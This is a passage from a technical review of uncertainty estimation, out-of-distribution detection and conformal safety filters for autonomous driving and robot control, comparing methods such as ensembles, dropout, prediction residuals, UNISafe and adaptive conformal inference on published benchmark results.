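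Monitors trained on examples of failure scored much higher, but according to the audit this was mostly because they recognised turns. One definition of failure was a planned heading that differed from the human driver's. Such differences are common in turns and rare on straight roads, so a monitor that received only the driving command, such as "turn left", reached an AUROC of 0.795. When the audit compared only strongly curved paths, the best AUROC for one type of failure was about 0.70. Adding the planner's internal code to simple facts such as speed, command and planned path either lowered the AUROC or raised it by too little to distinguish from chance.

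If failures cluster in turns, a score that rises in every turn will appear to predict failure. Matched-time evaluation solves the same problem in simulated control. *Fail2Drive* (2026), a benchmark built on the CARLA simulator, partly addresses it for driving. It pairs each altered route with an ordinary one that has the same traffic situation in the same place, so recognising the junction doesn't help a detector tell the two apart.

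The audit did not cover ensembles or dropout. The best recent result for dropout comes from *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (2026), in which simulated cars learn by driving among copies of themselves. Each car earns a reward for increasing its neighbours' dropout uncertainty, which creates difficult encounters to learn from. The researchers sorted 113,000 episodes from 10,000 unused maps into ten equal groups by uncertainty. In the group with the lowest uncertainty, 1.01 per cent of cars crashed, left the road or failed to finish. The rate rose with each group, reaching 14.96 per cent in the highest.

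After a simple conversion, the scores also gave failure probabilities that were wrong by only about 1.4 percentage points on average. This is good calibration, and a developer could use the scores to identify encounters that need more training. They would make a poor alarm, though, because 85 per cent of the episodes in the most uncertain group ended without a failure. The unused maps came from the same collection as the others, so the test measured difficulty more than novelty. Each score covers a whole episode, so the result does not show how long before a crash the uncertainty rises.

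Some planners produce a confidence score from one pass through one network, without dropout or an ensemble. *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes several, including VADv2, which assigns a probability to each of 4,096 candidate paths, and TransFuser++, which can use the confidence of the component that picks its speed. As with the predicted variance of a single dynamics model, no training example constrains these scores on unfamiliar roads.

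*Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (Guo and Su, 2026) describes the same weakness in networks that forecast where other road users will go. In unfamiliar traffic, the forecasts can remain plausible while their accuracy collapses, and the network's uncertainty estimate does not rise. Guo and Su monitor the forecast errors instead. They found that errors in normal driving switch among a few hidden regimes, each with its own typical error size, and they fit a statistical model to this pattern. Their monitor raises an alarm when recent errors no longer fit the model.

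The method shortened the detection delay on three datasets of real driving, which is some of the best evidence that prediction errors are a useful signal outside a simulator. It also deals sensibly with some normal traffic being harder to predict than the rest. But the errors can be measured only after the other vehicles have moved, so a forecast for the next few seconds can be wrong for part of that time before enough evidence accumulates.

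*Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested two general vision-language models on Fail2Drive scenarios that were new to the monitor. Used directly, Qwen identified about 5 per cent of the unsafe cases and Cosmos about 39 per cent. With a small trained network on top and a threshold calibrated on other scenarios, the figures rose to 90 and 88 per cent. The models therefore contained useful information that their answers did not reflect. Extracting it required labelled examples of safe and unsafe driving, which ensembles, dropout and prediction residuals do not need.

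### Dropout and ensembles in the seconds before a crash

Research on warnings before a crash began with much simpler systems. Michelmore, Kwiatkowska and Gal (2018), in *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*, applied MC-dropout to networks that steer a car from camera images. They used the Udacity simulator, which has closed tracks for testing lane-keeping, and drove at about 15 mph (7 m/s). One network predicted the steering angle as a number. The other chose among 200 intervals of a quarter of a degree, and its uncertainty score was the mutual information

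I = H(average of the pₜ) − average of the H(pₜ)

where pₜ is the distribution over steering intervals on pass t, and H is again a measure of spread, here the Shannon entropy. The formula has the same form as the Jensen-Rényi divergence for ensembles, so it is high when the individual passes are confident but favour different angles.

Michelmore and colleagues labelled 200 images by hand according to whether the predicted angle would keep the car on the road. Mutual information from one network distinguished safe from unsafe angles with an AUROC of 0.77, while the variance of another network's predictions had an AUROC of 0.64. Because the networks differed, the comparison does not isolate the effect of using mutual information instead of variance.

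They then recorded the uncertainty before crashes and before ordinary moments. Mutual information worked best three seconds ahead, when it flagged 73 per cent of the crashes and 28 per cent of the ordinary moments. The simulator sent six images a second, so applying the same threshold to every image would raise between one and two false alarms per second. In the first five crashes, the score first crossed its threshold between 3.5 and 7.5 seconds before impact, but at that false alarm rate, some crossings that early would happen by chance.

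In *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024), Grewal, Tonella and Stocco made the most direct comparison of dropout and ensembles in driving. They also used the Udacity simulator and a lane-keeping network, with a car travelling at 30 mph (13 m/s). They trained the networks on more than 32,000 images of sunny driving. Their test recordings contained 265 failures in which a car left the track, which they sorted into three groups. The first came from severe changes in weather and light, such as snow at night, and the second from milder rain, fog and snow. In the third, the weather was sunny, but the network driving the car was faulty because of deliberate errors in its training.

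For each failure, the researchers took the highest uncertainty score in a window one, two or three seconds earlier. They set the alarm threshold from scores in normal driving. The ensemble members differed only in their random initial weights and the order of the training examples. For dropout, the researchers tried rates from 0.05 to 0.35 and between 2 and 128 forward passes, and 0.05 was the best rate.

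The table averages the results over the three groups and the three windows. SelfOracle is an earlier novelty detector that measures how badly a network trained on sunny images reconstructs the current image.

| Method | Failures caught | Alarms that were correct | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout, 32 passes | 92% | 37% | 13.6 ms |
| Ensemble of 5 | 94% | 78% | 2.5 ms |
| Ensemble of 50 | 94% | 96% | 17.7 ms |
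| SelfOracle | 79% | 60% | 12.8 ms |

Dropout caught nearly as many failures as the ensembles but raised more false alarms, which accounted for almost all of its disadvantage. More passes did not help, and with 128 passes still about 36 per cent of its alarms were correct. On F3, a combined score that penalises missed failures more than false alarms, the ensembles scored 90 to 94 and dropout 73 to 76.

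The ensemble of five was also more than five times as fast as dropout, because dropout needed 32 passes and the ensemble's networks, at about 5 megabytes each, were small enough to run in parallel on an ordinary processor. Modern driving planners are far larger, so an ensemble of them might not have the same speed advantage.

The ensembles missed more failures when they had to warn earlier. An ensemble of five models caught every failure one second ahead, 97 per cent two seconds ahead and 84 per cent three seconds ahead. The decline came from tests with mild weather and faulty networks. In severe weather, the same ensemble still caught every failure three seconds ahead, probably because the whole drive looked unfamiliar. A car at 30 mph travels 40 metres in three seconds, and Grewal and colleagues cite earlier work in which three seconds was enough to prevent a failure in this simulator.

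Grewal and colleagues say in their abstract that ensembles catch most failures without any false alarms. In severe weather, however, only 42 per cent of the alarms from the ensembles of five and ten models were correct, compared with all of those from the ensemble of 50. They also chose each method's best settings using the same failures on which they report the results, so all the figures are probably somewhat optimistic. They set the ensembles' threshold with the aim of flagging no more than 0.1 per cent of normal windows. With one-second windows, that allows a false alarm about every 17 minutes. Failures were common in their recordings, but on a road where failures are rare, nearly every alarm would still be false.

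The runs with faulty driving networks help show what the scores measure, because the weather and track were familiar. SelfOracle caught 57 per cent of these failures and the ensemble of five caught 92 per cent. Grewal and colleagues ran newly trained, sound networks on recordings of the faulty ones, so the ensemble could respond only to what the camera showed, not to faults inside the driving networks. Its members may have disagreed because the car was drifting towards the edge of the track, and good driving rarely produces that view.

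None of these networks predicts the next state, so the study did not test prediction residuals. It also used only one car on empty tracks. Ensembles gave fewer false alarms than dropout, which agrees with McAllister and colleagues' findings and with the earlier tests in small simulated tasks. This is the firmest conclusion available about the two methods in driving.

### Planning by the most pessimistic model

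An alarm three seconds before a crash still leaves the car to find a safe way out. Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, used an ensemble for both purposes. Their method, robust imitative planning, trains several networks on recordings of expert driving. Given a scene x, network k assigns each possible path y a probability density qₖ(y | x), which is high if an expert would be likely to follow that path. The uncertainty of a path is the variance of log qₖ(y | x) across the networks. The planner then chooses

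y\* = the path with the highest value of minₖ log qₖ(y | x)

with an added term that favours paths ending near the destination. It judges each path by whichever network rates it lowest, so a path needs to look acceptable to all of them.

Suppose a car trained on ordinary junctions reaches a roundabout. Three networks give the path straight over the central island log densities of −1, −1 and −10, and the path round it −5, −4 and −6. A planner that used only the first network would drive over the island. A planner that averaged the three would too, because the averages are −4 and −5. A worst-case planner, which scores each path by its lowest log density, compares −10 with −6 and goes round. The networks disagree more about the path over the island (variance 18) than about the path round it (0.7), and the worst-case planner tends to avoid paths with high disagreement. This is good for driving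 but complicates detection, because an alarm based on disagreement about the chosen path may not go off even in a very unfamiliar place.

Filos and colleagues built CARNOVEL, a set of unfamiliar scenes in CARLA, to test the method. They trained the networks on an autopilot's driving in one simulated town, then tested them on CARNOVEL's roundabouts, hills, turns that were not right angles and a busy town. The table gives the percentage of journeys completed without an accident or a traffic violation.

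| Planner | Unusual turns | Hills | Roundabouts | Busy town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 74 | 70 | 20 | 47 |
| Ensemble, most optimistic member | 69 | 75 | 6 | 51 |
| Ensemble, average | 84 | 98 | 38 | 65 |
| Ensemble, most pessimistic member | 87 | 88 | 42 | 63 |

The single network almost completely solved the standard CARLA challenge, where the test scenes resemble the training scenes, but it completed only a fifth of the roundabouts. The pessimistic ensemble completed twice as many. Following the most optimistic member worked worse on roundabouts than using one network, which supports the view that planners tend to choose plans that their models wrongly rate as good. Averaging did about as well as pessimism. The standard errors for unusual turns were as high as 14 percentage points, so the differences on that task may be due to chance.

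Filos and colleagues tested detection by collecting 50 scenes per method that ended in a crash and measuring the uncertainty four seconds beforehand. They report that the ensemble's variance was a useful indicator but the single network's log density was not. They present this as a plot, without a detection rate or a false-alarm rate, so the success rates are stronger evidence. Those rates show that an ensemble can choose better in unfamiliar places, but it still failed in more than half of the roundabouts.

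In a further version, the car signals an expert driver to take over when the variance passes a threshold, then learns from the expert's path. Success on the hardest scenes rose with the number of demonstrations. Filos and colleagues warn that a network updated this way may forget what it learned earlier.

CARNOVEL changes the shape of the road, which the car can sense before it acts, and contains no dynamics shift such as ice. The results therefore support ensembles for the kind of shift that ensembles should handle best.

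### Comparing a predicted road with the real one

The newest driving world models generate video of possible futures, which a detector could compare with what the camera records next. The comparison works only if the generated futures vary as much as real traffic does. *DriveOddsBench* (2026) tested this by drawing 16 futures from each model and measuring quantities such as the gap to the vehicle ahead. If the real outcome and the 16 samples came from the same distribution, the real one would be equally likely to take any rank among the 17 values, so it would be the highest or lowest in 2/17 of cases (11.8 per cent).

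In the tests, the real outcome fell outside all 16 samples in 28 to 61 per cent of cases, depending on the model, which is 2.4 to 5.2 times as often as expected. With only two samples, it did so 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as expected, so testing with few samples would have hidden most of the problem.

These models are overconfident about ordinary traffic, so the simplest surprise detector, which raises an alarm whenever the observed outcome falls outside the range of the model's samples, would raise false alarms constantly. PEDM, which accepts any outcome that matches at least one sample, would have the same problem. Calibrating a threshold on normal driving would remove most of the false alarms, but a real hazard would then have to produce a larger error to be detected.

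*Exploring the Potential of World Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Bogdoll, Bosch and colleagues, 2023) describes how one world model could supply several detectors. The encoder and decoder can reconstruct the current image, and a poor reconstruction may indicate strange weather or an unknown object. The dynamics model can predict the next images, and a large error may reveal strange behaviour that no single frame would show, such as a driver breaking a traffic rule. Confidence scores and unusual latent states could flag a change in the whole scene. The paper proposes a design and reports no detection results.

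Bogdoll and colleagues note that the first of these signals can miss unknown objects, because a well-trained encoder and decoder can often reconstruct things they have never seen. The signal can also raise an alarm for familiar objects. In one of their examples, a world model's reconstruction of a street leaves out a cyclist. An alarm there would draw attention to a vulnerable road user, but cyclists are a normal part of traffic, so the detector would also go off on many ordinary streets.

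A small hazard can also have little effect on the average error over an image. Suppose a camera image has 576,000 pixels and a pedestrian fills 1,000 of them. If the world model leaves the pedestrian out and each of those pixels is wrong by 100 brightness levels, the average error rises by only 0.17 levels. A slight change in daylight that shifts every pixel by two levels raises it by 2, more than ten times as much.

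*UMAD* (2024) and *Camera-based Anomaly Detection with Generative World Models* (Ollick, 2024) both address this by scoring objects separately. They use MUVO, a driving world model that takes camera and laser data, and a second network that divides the image into objects without human labels. UMAD compares the camera image with MUVO's reconstruction of it. Ollick also uses MUVO's predictions of future images, and adds measures of texture and content to the difference in brightness, because two images can differ in many pixels and still show the same scene. Both methods use an image model trained without anomalies, so they don't need examples of hazards.

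Domberg and Schildbach (2025), in *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference*, tested the prediction error on a small, real quadcopter rather than a car. They used DreamerV3 to predict the quadcopter's position, speed and acceleration over the next 16 steps, then compared the predictions with the measurements. When they hit the quadcopter with a broomstick, the error rose to a clear peak and then returned to its earlier level.

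Between such events, the error fluctuated more in the real flight than in simulation, because the simulation did not match the machine exactly. In some other tests, the average error did not rise above the noise even though individual measurements clearly changed. This is the pedestrian problem again, in a system with far fewer values than an image. The broomstick also directly affected the quadcopter's motion, as a skid would affect a car's. A child about to step off the pavement would not affect the car's motion, so this experiment supports using residuals to detect dynamics shifts more than hazards ahead.

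Most work on driving world models uses disagreement for a different purpose. *InDRiVE* (2025) adds an ensemble of predictors to DreamerV3 in CARLA and, like Plan2Explore, rewards the car for reaching states where the predictors disagree. The car explores without a task, then learns specific driving tasks with a little further training. Successful exploration shows that disagreement leads to useful training data, but not that it rises before a collision. The car is also trained to seek out disagreement, whereas a safety monitor would require it to avoid disagreement.

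Other recent systems train a separate part of the world model to recognise danger. *SafeDriveVLA* (2026) encodes two consecutive frames together, so that each latent state contains a quarter of a second of motion, because a single frame does not show how fast the surrounding traffic is moving. This avoids at least one possible cause of the failure that Khan and Šiljak found in Push-T, where the predictor had access to the motion but did not use it. *SafeDriveVLA* then trains a small network to recognise hazards from latent states and applies it to 5,095 clips that began without a hazard.

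The predicted latent states gave a better warning than the first frame at every distance into the future. They closed between 49 and 78 per cent of the gap in warning quality between the first frame and the real later frame. A planner can therefore get some warning of a hazard from an imagined rollout, before any prediction residual exists. But the small network learned from examples of known hazards, so its success is little evidence that it would detect kinds of danger missing from its training.

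*SAFER* (2026) uses such a predictor to control the car. Its world model estimates the probability of a collision for each candidate plan, and the planner avoids the riskier ones. At 315 moments in the tests, the model put the chance of a collision above 50 per cent for the plan that a simpler imitation policy preferred. The planner nearly always found an alternative that the model rated as safe, and in 92 per cent of these moments no collision followed within three seconds. Some of the original plans might also have been harmless, so this figure is not the share of crashes prevented.

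Over 228 simulated episodes, the car still collided 68 times while moving: 47 times with a vehicle, 20 times with a pedestrian and once with a fixed object. In 98 per cent of the 315 flagged moments, the model rated the plan the car followed as safe. About one in twelve of the 315 ended in a collision within three seconds, so at least some of those collisions must have followed plans that the model had rated safe.

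## Setting the alarm threshold and acting on it

To use a score as an alarm, someone has to choose a threshold and decide what the system should do when the score crosses it. A high AUROC doesn't determine either choice. PEDM had a high AUROC on Reacher, but its alarm came far too late. Even a timely alarm is useless unless the system can switch to a safer action.

### A threshold from nine ordinary stops

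Conformal prediction sets a threshold from familiar cases that the model did not see in training. Its simplest form, split conformal prediction, has four steps:

1. Hold back N familiar cases and train the model on the rest.
2. Compute the detector's score for each held-back case and sort the scores.
3. Choose an acceptable false-alarm rate α and take the k-th smallest score as the threshold, where k = (1 − α)(N + 1), rounded up.
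4. Raise an alarm when a new score exceeds the threshold.

Suppose a developer holds back nine ordinary stops on dry roads and accepts a false-alarm rate of 20 per cent. The prediction residuals, in m/s, are 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.11, 0.15, 0.19, 0.24, 0.31 and 0.45. Then k = 0.8 × 10 = 8, so the threshold is the eighth-smallest residual, 0.31 m/s. The first step on ice, with a residual of 2.25 m/s, sets off the alarm.

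If a new ordinary stop is exchangeable with the nine earlier ones, its residual is equally likely to take any of the ten ranks. Exchangeability means that shuffling the old and new cases would not change their joint probability. The new residual exceeds the threshold only if it ranks ninth or tenth, so the false-alarm rate is 20 per cent. This holds regardless of the shape of the distribution or the quality of the model.

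Lower false-alarm rates require more data. For a rate of 5 per cent, k would be 10, but there is no tenth residual, so the threshold becomes infinite and the alarm never goes off. The developer needs at least 19 stops for a 5 per cent rate and 99 for 1 per cent. If the car checks itself every half-second and the developer accepts one false alarm an hour, the rate is 1 in 7,200, which requires at least 7,199 stops.

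The bound also holds only on average over the calibration sets the developer might have collected. The actual false-alarm rate has a standard deviation of 12 percentage points around a mean of 20 per cent with nine stops, falling to 1.3 points with 999.

The argument does not cover unfamiliar cases. A detector with random scores would meet the same bound but catch only 20 per cent of icy stops. Ensemble disagreement cannot detect the first step on ice, so it would do no better there.

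### Can a threshold guarantee detection?

*Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* claims a guaranteed rate of catching unfamiliar transitions. Its detector uses five conditional variational autoencoders. Each compresses the next state into a short code, then reconstructs it with the current state as context. Transitions that were rare in training tend to give large reconstruction errors, and the alarm goes off when all five errors reach the threshold.

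The calibration data come only from the training environment, so they cannot bound how many unfamiliar transitions the detector catches. The published procedure sets the threshold so that a share δ of the calibration errors fall below it, and the paper claims a detection rate of 1 − δ. With δ = 0.05, about 95 per cent of ordinary errors lie above the threshold, and at least 75 per cent of ordinary transitions would set off the alarm. The paper notes that a high guaranteed detection rate brings a high false-alarm rate.

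The score is better than the guarantee, and the AUROCs below measure the score without depending on the disputed threshold. The paper compares the score with PEDM and with the dropout detector of Sedlmeier and colleagues, which measures uncertainty about future reward. "Unfamiliar states" are rarely visited states in an unchanged environment, and "changed physics" means altered parameters such as gravity or mass.

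| Environment | Unfamiliar states, dropout | Unfamiliar states, autoencoders | Changed physics, dropout | Changed physics, PEDM | Changed physics, autoencoders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon lander | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Ant | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.38 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Pendulum | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| CartPole | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.74 |

This is a rare direct comparison of dropout with detectors that use the outcome of an action. Dropout nearly matched the autoencoders on unfamiliar states but did clearly worse when the physics changed, as the examples of the car at 45 m/s and the car on ice would suggest. The team that developed the autoencoder detector also ran the tests, so the detector's narrow leads deserve less weight than the difference between dropout's results in the two cases.

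Bounding how often the detector misses a case requires examples of the cases it must catch. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) calibrates on held-out unsafe actions instead of ordinary ones. The same counting argument then bounds how often the filter accepts an unsafe action, but the bound holds only for hazards like those in the calibration set.

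### UNISafe: treating uncertainty as a failure

Successive steps of a run are not exchangeable, because a damp stretch of road affects many in a row. Seo and colleagues therefore calibrate on whole runs in UNISafe, a filter that checks each action before a robot carries it out. For each held-out run, they find the level of ensemble disagreement that only 5 per cent of its steps exceed. They then use conformal prediction to set the threshold ε from these values. The probability is at least 95 per cent that no more than 5 per cent of the steps in a new run under familiar conditions will exceed ε.

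Setting the threshold from the highest disagreement in each run would have kept most familiar runs free of alarms, but Seo and colleagues found that this made the threshold too high to catch many unfamiliar transitions. Their looser rule would still allow six false alarms a minute in a car that checks itself every half-second.

UNISafe acts on the score through a safety margin. A classifier trained on labelled images gives each latent state z a margin ℓ(z), which is negative for known failures such as a toppled block. UNISafe replaces it with

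m = min{ℓ(z), κ(ε − u)}

where u is the disagreement, measured by the Jensen-Rényi divergence, about the transition that led to z, and κ is a positive constant. A transition with too much disagreement gets a negative margin, so the filter treats it like a known failure. The filter then learns a value for each state:

V(z) = min{m, the highest V(z′) that any action can reach}

V is the lowest safety margin the robot will meet if it acts as safely as possible from now on. If V is negative, the robot can no longer avoid a failure. The filter allows a proposed action when V at the predicted next state is above a small limit. Otherwise, a backup policy trained to keep V high takes over. If disagreement about the backup action also exceeds the threshold ε, the robot halts.

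Seo and colleagues first tested the filter on a simulated car that moves at constant speed and can only steer. The unsafe zone lay entirely outside the training data. With the calibrated threshold, the filter's balanced accuracy was 0.94. Raising the threshold by 0.3 reduced it to 0.71, because the filter detected only 43 per cent of unsafe states instead of 95 per cent. Lowering the threshold by 0.3 gave 0.90, with more safe states rejected. Replacing the Jensen-Rényi divergence with the plain variance of the ensemble members' predictions gave 0.93, so in this test the choice of threshold affected accuracy far more than the choice of formula.

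The benefit depended on gaps in the data. In a version with an obstacle, the training set contained 1,000 careful runs and 50 random ones, some of which hit the obstacle. UNISafe scored 0.93, and a filter that used only the recorded failures scored 0.84. With 500 random runs instead of 50, both scored 0.97.

A harder test used a simulated robot arm that had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without dropping the top one. The table gives results over 1,000 starting positions.

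| Filter | Succeeded | Failed | Unfinished | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe with plain variance | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

UNISafe halved the failures and completed more tasks than the unfiltered robot, though it left 8 per cent of tasks unfinished. Plain variance, which was nearly as good in the simple car test, prevented slightly more failures here but left 28 per cent unfinished. The share of unfinished tasks also depended on the policy being filtered. When Seo and colleagues used a policy that imitated successful runs, UNISafe cut failures from 44 to 15 per cent, but unfinished tasks rose from 4 to 28 per cent.

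They also replayed 50 failed attempts at the block-stacking game Jenga on a real robot arm. The tower fell in 8 per cent of replays with UNISafe and in 82 per cent with the filter that ignored uncertainty. UNISafe's threshold came from only 30 calibration runs, so its true false-alarm rate could easily be 5 percentage points off target.

Seo and colleagues state that their guarantee covers the detection threshold, not the safety of the whole filter. They also assume that no unknown disturbance, such as ice, appears during operation.

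### Thresholds that follow the error

A threshold calibrated once, on dry roads, stays the same when the road freezes. Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, instead adjusts the threshold while the system runs. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) applies it to latent error, the size of the prediction residual in latent space.

At each step t, the method sets a radius qₜ that should contain the latent error in all but a share α of steps. The radius is the (1 − αₜ) quantile of past errors, where αₜ starts at α and then follows the rule

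αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − missₜ)

Here missₜ is 1 if the error exceeded the radius and 0 otherwise, and λ controls how fast αₜ adjusts. Cao and Bansal use α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05. Each miss lowers αₜ by 0.04, which widens the radius, and each hit raises αₜ by 0.01, which lets the radius shrink. These changes cancel out when one step in five is a miss. Five misses in a row at the start take αₜ from 0.2 to 0, where the radius becomes infinite.

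Over T steps, the share of misses obeys

|share of misses − α| ≤ (max{α, 1 − α} + λ) / (λT)

Adding up the updates shows why. The share of misses minus α equals the total decrease in αₜ divided by λT. That decrease is bounded because αₜ stays between −λ and 1 + λ, regardless of the errors. When αₜ falls below 0, the radius is infinite, so no miss can occur and αₜ rises again. When αₜ exceeds 1, every step counts as a miss and αₜ falls.

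The bound does not require exchangeability, so it holds even on ice, but it is loose over short periods. With Cao and Bansal's settings, the right-hand side is 17/T, so over 1,000 steps the share of misses must be within 1.7 percentage points of 20 per cent. An icy stop lasts about 26 half-second steps, and the bound allows misses in up to 85 per cent of them. It also gives a miss just before a crash the same weight as any other.

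The filter finds the lowest safety value among all latent states within the radius of the predicted next state. If that value is below a limit, the backup policy takes over. When predictions are accurate, the radius is small and the filter rarely interferes. The filter starts with the widest radius because there are no prediction errors to base it on yet.

Cao and Bansal cap the radius because distant latent codes may not correspond to any real situation. They choose the cap by calibrating on familiar runs, so the bound they prove for the capped radius holds only if the new run is exchangeable with the calibration runs, an assumption that adaptive inference had removed. On a slippery road unlike those in the calibration runs, every error could exceed the cap.

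### Slippery zones and stale images

Their first test put a simulated car through a zone where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in any training run. UNISafe's disagreement hardly changed when the car entered the zone, and it stayed below the threshold until the car hit an obstacle. A map of the disagreement score across positions and headings showed no noticeable difference inside the zone. Latent error rose sharply on entry, and the filter steered the car away in time. This is one illustrative case without a success rate, but it agrees with Khan and Šiljak's slippery-floor result.

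Another adaptive filter, ACoFi, also crashed. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) introduced this filter, which estimates how safe an action is, takes it, and computes a new estimate from the next image. If the first estimate was too optimistic, ACoFi requires a wider margin next time. Cao and Bansal object that the two estimates can agree while both are wrong, because they rely on the same learned safety value. In the slippery zone, the gap between them stayed at zero for several steps.

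In a second simulation, a robot arm had to place a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. Cao and Bansal disturbed the world model by changing the length of its time steps or by giving it old images. Under these changes, their filter completed the most tasks and failed much less often than ACoFi or a filter with no adaptation. UNISafe failed least but often stalled, because its ensemble disagreed so frequently in this more complex task that the backup policy kept taking control.

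The hardware test used a robot arm that tips a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. Cao and Bansal replayed 20 failed and 20 successful recordings in each of three conditions with four filters, for 480 runs. When the recorded motion jerked the tomato out of the pan, their filter and UNISafe rescued many of the failed attempts, while the other two filters rescued few. The jerk is an unusual action, and the ensemble takes actions as part of its input.

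When the images were ten steps old (about two-thirds of a second), Cao and Bansal's filter rescued twice as many attempts as the best competing method. Each old image looked normal, so the ensemble members agreed, but the latent error stayed high throughout. Searching for the worst nearby state raised the filter's computing time from about 17 to 40 milliseconds per step, within the 67 available. The robot replayed recordings, so these runs could not show whether a filter would make it stall.

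### Planning within familiar ground

Some methods have no alarm at all and steer the planner away from unfamiliar states instead. Jing and Boularias (2025), in *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection*, train a variational autoencoder to reconstruct the latent states in DINO-WM's training data. It reconstructs unfamiliar states badly, so the planner minimises

cost = distance from the goal + w × sum of reconstruction errors along the plan

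where w sets how strongly the planner avoids novelty. They trained the world models on little data and tested them on three simulated tasks. The final arrangement came closer to the goal by 7 per cent for a pile of grains, 27 per cent for a rope and 42 per cent for a cloth.

Using a penalty means tuning its weight w instead of a threshold. For the cloth, the distance from the goal was 9.2 with no penalty, 5.4 with w = 0.25 and 8.2 with w = 0.375. Jing and Boularias suggest that a large penalty outweighs the goal. They used five scenes per task and report the best weight for each, so the gains are probably somewhat overstated.

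The autoencoder also scores only the predicted state, not the transition that led to it. If a world model wrongly predicts a familiar state from an unfamiliar situation, as in the rollouts of Berger and colleagues, the penalty disappears just when it is needed. Seo and colleagues found the same weakness with a simulated car. Scoring latent states by how common they were gave a balanced accuracy of 0.77, compared with 0.92 when the score also used the action.

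*Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) builds conformal bounds into the planner. The method calibrates a bound on one-step prediction error, then carries it forward to get a widening tube of possible futures. The planner accepts a plan only if the whole tube stays within the safe region and the range of the calibration data. The chance of the bound failing at any of T steps stays at or below δ if each step has a failure probability of at most δ/T. A 20-step plan with δ = 0.1 therefore allows 0.5 per cent per step, which requires at least 199 calibration cases. The bound again assumes that errors in use resemble those in calibration, so it offers no protection when conditions change, for example on ice.

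### The price of caution

A filter could avoid accepting any dangerous action by refusing every action. Huriot and colleagues criticise UNISafe for excess caution of this kind, because it can keep a robot out of places that are new but harmless. Mootz and colleagues measured how much of this caution comes from the latent state itself.

Mootz and colleagues compared three safety filters in a simulated maze where a planner pushes a ball to a goal. A block is placed at random and appears only in the camera image. Each filter checks every action the planner proposes and brakes if it rejects one. All three were calibrated to accept about 2 per cent of unsafe actions. The first filter uses the world model's ordinary latent state. The second uses the latent state of a world model that was also trained to predict safety labels. The third has its own encoder, trained only on those labels.

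The first two filters rejected 30 and 32 per cent of the safe recorded actions, and the filter with its own encoder rejected 16 per cent. The next table shows the results of running the planner with each filter. Goals and stalls are shares of the episodes in which the ball could reach the goal, and collisions are shares of all episodes.

| Filter reads | Goal reached | Stalled | Hit a wall | Hit the block |
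|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 72% | 0% | 37% | 11% |
| Ordinary latent state | 39% | 61% | 1% | 3% |
| Latent state trained with safety labels | 32% | 68% | 0% | 1% |
| Separate safety encoder | 72% | 22% | 6% | 1% |

The ordinary latent state had lost information about the block. Mootz and colleagues built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was safe in one scene and dangerous in the other. The first filter classified both scenes the same way in every pair. The filter with its own encoder distinguished them in 86 per cent of pairs.

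If safe and dangerous situations share a latent state, a filter that relies on that state must treat them alike. If nine safe cases and one dangerous case share a state, for example, the filter can reject the dangerous one only by rejecting all ten. Calibration cannot restore the missing information, so it meets its target by moving the threshold until the filter rejects enough cases, both safe and dangerous.

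A filter can also meet the target on average while missing one kind of danger much more often. The first filter accepted 1.8 per cent of all unsafe actions but 15 per cent of those that were unsafe because of the block. The overall rate stayed low because the filter was strict near walls.

A filter that is allowed to accept more unsafe actions refuses fewer safe ones. When Mootz and colleagues raised the share of unsafe actions the first filter could accept from 2 to 10 per cent, the share of safe actions it refused fell from 30 to 11 per cent. At 20 per cent, all three filters refused about 4 per cent of safe actions. The study covers only one maze and one world model. Its calibration hazards came from random actions, so the 2 per cent target may not hold for the actions a planner proposes.

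### Before the outcome and after it

Filters that act on disagreement can stop a car from entering an unfamiliar situation. At 29 m/s, just inside the training data, a filter like UNISafe could block further acceleration and brake, because braking at that speed is familiar. At 45 m/s it would be too late, because the ensemble's predictions for braking also disagree and the backup action fails the same test. A car at that speed cannot simply halt either.

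A filter that acts on prediction errors can respond to ice only after the car does something that reveals it, such as braking. Suppose a planner's dry-road model predicts a stopping distance of 33 metres, and the car starts braking 40 metres from a stationary queue. The first large residual appears half a second later, with 30 metres left. The car is then travelling at 19.25 m/s and needs another 124 metres to stop, so no threshold could have triggered the alarm early enough. If the car had tested its brakes 150 metres from the queue, the same residual would have appeared with 140 metres left, and the car could have stopped in time.

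Some failures give earlier signs. In the tomato test with old images, the latent error was high well before the tomato left the pan, so Cao and Bansal's filter had time to intervene. A collision caused by one wrong step on a clear, familiar road gives no such early sign.

If a car uses both signals and each may flag 5 per cent of ordinary steps, together they may flag up to 10 per cent. A developer who wants to keep the total at 5 per cent has to set stricter thresholds for both, so each will miss more out-of-distribution steps.
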